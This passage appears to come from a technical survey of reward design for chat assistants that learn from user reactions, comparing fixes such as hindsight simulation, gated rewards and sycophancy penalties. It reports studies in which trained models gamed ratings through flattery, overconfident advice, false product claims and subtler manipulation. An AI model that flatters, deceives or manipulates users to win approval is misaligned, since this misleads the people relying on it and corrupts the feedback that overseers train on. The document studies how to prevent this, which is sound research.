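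A baseline that keeps updating can even make candour harder to learn. Suppose a user's chance of thanking the assistant was 0.42, and the overconfident assistant raises it to 0.78. With α = 0.1, the baseline for thanks will on average reach about 0.65 after ten conversations and eventually approach 0.78. If the assistant then gives candid advice, the chance of thanks returns to 0.42 and the reward falls well below the baseline. To avoid this, the developer could compute the baseline from conversations held before training.

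The satisfaction benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes a different adjustment, which fits a judge's scores to each user's rating habits. One version adds the same amount to every score in a group of conversations, so that their average matches the user's past average. Another keeps only the order of the judge's scores and assigns ratings in the same proportions as the user's past ratings. Both make sense for predicting how a particular user would rate a conversation. They would be useless for comparing policies if a developer applied them to each policy separately, because every policy would get about the same average, whether it flattered the user or gave better advice.

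### Counting a reaction only when other evidence supports it

A developer can also make a reaction count in proportion to how well other evidence supports it:

r = (1 − w) · Q + w · g · y

where Q is the quality of the advice as the judge sees it, w is the reply weight, y is the user's reaction, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that comes from a separate check. The refusal check in WildReward was a rule of this kind for one sort of complaint.

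Hao and colleagues use a similar factor to decide what a reaction is about. When a user complains, the system may have looked up the wrong preference, or the language model may have written a bad answer. If none of the stored preferences resembled the user's request, the system attributes the complaint to the lookup and multiplies the reward by 0.9. If it had found a relevant preference, the lookup is probably not at fault, and the system multiplies the reward by 0.2. The two values are rules of thumb, but without the factor, the numbers describing each user grew far too large and drifted in the wrong direction.

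In the bicycle example, suppose the check accepts all thanks for the candid answer and a share q of the thanks for the overconfident one. The overconfident policy then scores 0.518 + 0.234q, which is below the candid policy's 0.686 when q is less than about 0.72, so the check needs to reject only about three in ten of the thanks for overconfident answers. Multiplying works better here than adding separate rewards, which is what Han and colleagues did with hearts, helpfulness and safety. In a sum, more hearts can make up for less help, but a multiplier of zero prevents a failed answer from gaining anything from the user's thanks, however warm.

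The quietly reassuring policy is harder to stop because everything it says is accurate. After a fact-check, all the users' thanks would still count and its score would stay at 0.746. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found that filtering training conversations with a separate judge led to subtler manipulation in some settings.

Even when the check can already assess the answer, a user's complaint can point the judge to a fault it overlooked. The case for counting verified thanks is weaker. They can help identify which of two accurate answers the user found easier to apply, but they may also favor the one that was more reassuring.

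### Asking after the consequences

The would-be mechanic would probably rate the overconfident answer differently after three months of six repairs a day. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds this delay into training using a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A "world model", which predicts outcomes, then generates the result, and an evaluator scores the conversation given that result.

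The important assumption is that the world model doesn't take the conversation as input. Its prediction of the outcome may still be wrong, but the assistant can't make that prediction more optimistic by sounding confident. Without hindsight, evaluators have to predict the outcome themselves, and the assistant can influence their prediction.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a customer choosing among three products. The chatbot could see all their features, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer's true utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings raised the average rating to 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered true utility to −0.71. In one example, the chatbot claimed that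 two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did. Training on ratings given with hindsight led to a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18. Hindsight still helped when the small chatbot model predicted the outcomes itself, with a true utility of 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. The participants rated the service on a five-point scale, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the product.

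| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

This is strong evidence that first impressions can mislead training, since the two chatbots' first ratings are almost the same. But shopping is an easy case, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the customer finds out immediately. A world model for the bicycle business would need to predict how many repairs one mechanic can manage. If it wrongly predicted twelve, it would favour the overconfident answer however it was worded.

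The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the possible error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with the length of the simulation. But if each month counts 90% as much as the one before, stopping after a year still leaves out about a quarter of the total weight. They suggest that more complex decisions will need simulations that adapt to what happens as they run.

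Hindsight ratings would penalise false encouragement more reliably than false discouragement, unless the simulation also showed users what they had missed. In the shopping study, participants who bought nothing received no new information before the second rating. Similarly, a user whom an assistant talks out of a good business plan doesn't find out that the advice was wrong, and may remain grateful for it.

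Hindsight also doesn't undo changes in what a person wants. Once Bob has come to believe conspiracy theories, he approves of them in retrospect too. Hindsight helps most when the assistant has misled users about facts that later become obvious.

### Crediting each message only with the next reply

Shorter credit is the easiest of these corrections to implement because it doesn't need a simulated state or a world model. The developer takes the user's next reply into account when scoring each message, and gives the message no credit for later scores.

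Giving each message only its own score can remove the reward for slow persuasion. Suppose an assistant makes small talk for three messages, which lowers the quality score of each by 0.02, and the rapport raises the score of its fourth message by 0.10. If all the messages share the total, the small talk earns a net 0.04. If each message gets only its own score, the small talk loses 0.06 and training discourages it, unless users reward the friendliness immediately.

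Crediting an answer only for what soon follows it still rewards praise that gets immediate thanks. Carroll and colleagues point out that this limit also keeps a system from learning to teach a complex idea over many steps, so it makes the most sense for tasks where each answer can stand alone.

A developer can delay a rating to benefit from hindsight without spreading the credit across other messages. For example, they could ask the user about one forecast three months later and give the resulting score only to the message that contained the forecast.

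### Good teaching also changes beliefs

The main objection to path-specific objectives is that people often ask an assistant for help because they want to change what they believe. The best policy in the example is the well-explained candid one, which gives sound advice that users come to trust for good reason. Its ordinary score is 0.794, but with the reference state it scores 0.686, the same as candid advice with a poor explanation. Carroll and colleagues raise the same objection to rewards based on how people would have changed without the AI. Using such rewards means giving up the chance for the AI to improve how people change, which may be the whole point of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

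One option is to protect less of the user's state. A developer could freeze trust and mood but leave understanding free to change, so that a clear explanation earns credit when the user asks better questions. They could also test understanding directly, for example by asking the would-be mechanic to work out how many repairs fit into a day with twenty minutes' driving between customers. Praise alone wouldn't help the user work that out. Testing works less well for beliefs with no agreed test, such as whether the user is ready to be self-employed.

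Carroll and colleagues consider a more general rule, which permits influence if every version of the user approves:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Here θ is a state of mind the user might be in, EU_θ(π) is the total value of policy π as judged from that state, and π₀ is a policy that does nothing. Converting Bob fails this test because the original Bob objects. But Diana's case has the same numbers, so her personal trainer would never be allowed to encourage her to exercise, even though she would later be glad. The rule could also forbid candid advice, if a user hoping for praise would rather have had no answer. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing may often be the only policy that passes.

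### Choosing the reference

A path-specific score also depends on which user state is used as the baseline. The state a user would reach under the candid policy is an attractive choice only because that policy gives good advice, and a developer who could already identify good advice would have less need for the method. Holding users in their initial state avoids that problem but preserves any misplaced confidence they started with. Carroll and colleagues compare policies with one that does nothing, and acknowledge that such a policy is hard to define in practice. Silence isn't neutral in a conversation, because someone who asks for an opinion will also react to getting no answer.

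In the simple formula, the reference changes the thanks part of every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The candid policy beats the overconfident one by 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042 with any reference. The choice of reference matters when the user's state affects how closely they check the assistant's work. Suppose a doubtful user notices a mistake in a spreadsheet half the time and a trusting user 10% of the time. With the candid policy as the reference, 20% of users are trusting and the mistake is noticed 42% of the time. With the overconfident policy as the reference, 80% are trusting and that falls to 18%. A more trusting reference therefore reduces the penalty for careless work.

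Farquhar and colleagues describe choosing which parts of the state to protect as a complicated ethical decision. In their framework, ordinary training is the special case where the policy being trained produces the state used for scoring, so a developer who keeps the ordinary reward is still making that decision, and probably choosing the worst option for this purpose. A reasonable safeguard would be to repeat the scoring with several references and look closely at any policies whose ranking changes.

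### Limiting agreement instead

A developer could also restrict the assistant's behaviour instead of correcting for the user's state. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, propose this for cases where the user has expressed a false belief. They require that training not make the model more likely to agree with that belief. Among the policies that satisfy this constraint, they choose the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

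They prove that this is equivalent to subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever the model agrees with the false belief:

λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}

β is the strength of the training and r is the reward. Before training, the model agrees with the user in some responses and corrects the user in others. The average of exp(βr) is m₁ over the agreeing responses and m₀ over the correcting ones. The penalty is zero if m₁ ≤ m₀.

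In the bicycle example, the false belief is the forecast of twelve repairs. Suppose every answer that endorses it scores 0.752 and every answer that corrects it scores 0.686. The penalty is then 0.066, the same as the overconfident policy's lead. If the untrained model endorsed the forecast 20% of the time, ordinary training with β = 50 would raise that to about 87%, while training with the penalty would leave it at 20%.

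Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. For each question, they generated 64 responses of each kind. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they had a model write several answers and selected the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. They haven't trained a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model was used to choose among several responses.

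The constraint is more practical than a frozen user because it doesn't require simulating a state of mind. But someone has to know that the user's belief is false, and a detector has to recognise agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutral wording is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement, and that training can exploit the detector's errors. The detector might well miss the quietly reassuring policy.

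The constraint also covers only part of the influence that a path-specific objective is meant to address. It misses a false booking confirmation, because the assistant isn't agreeing with a mistake the user has already made. It can also miss praise for the user's character, which needn't endorse any false belief. Since the constraint only prevents sycophancy from increasing, a model that was already sycophantic can stay that way.

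### When one correction strengthens another bias

A penalty on one habit can make another more common. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with a penalty on long answers, a common correction because reward models often favour length. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with no penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, four times each. As the penalty increased, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right, and training without the penalty caused none of these changes.

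Correcting for length therefore produced the kind of overconfidence that makes the bicycle advice misleading. Length is also linked to agreement. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Penalising length might therefore favour siding with the user, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in their training experiment.

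Something similar could happen after a correction for the user's state. If users' thanks no longer raised the reward, an assistant could still raise it by leading users towards easy follow-up questions, such as which van to buy.

A developer could easily miss such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test confined to a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. The trained policy will write different responses, and the moved bias may appear only in those. The reply swap has the same limitation because it uses finished conversations. It could correctly measure a reply weight of zero while the policy was learning to exploit something else.

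They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model briefly or to select the best of several responses, and repeating this with at least two different starting models. Researchers should then measure length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to establish that it removed a bias without creating another. For conversations, researchers should also measure what users believe afterwards and how difficult their follow-up questions are.
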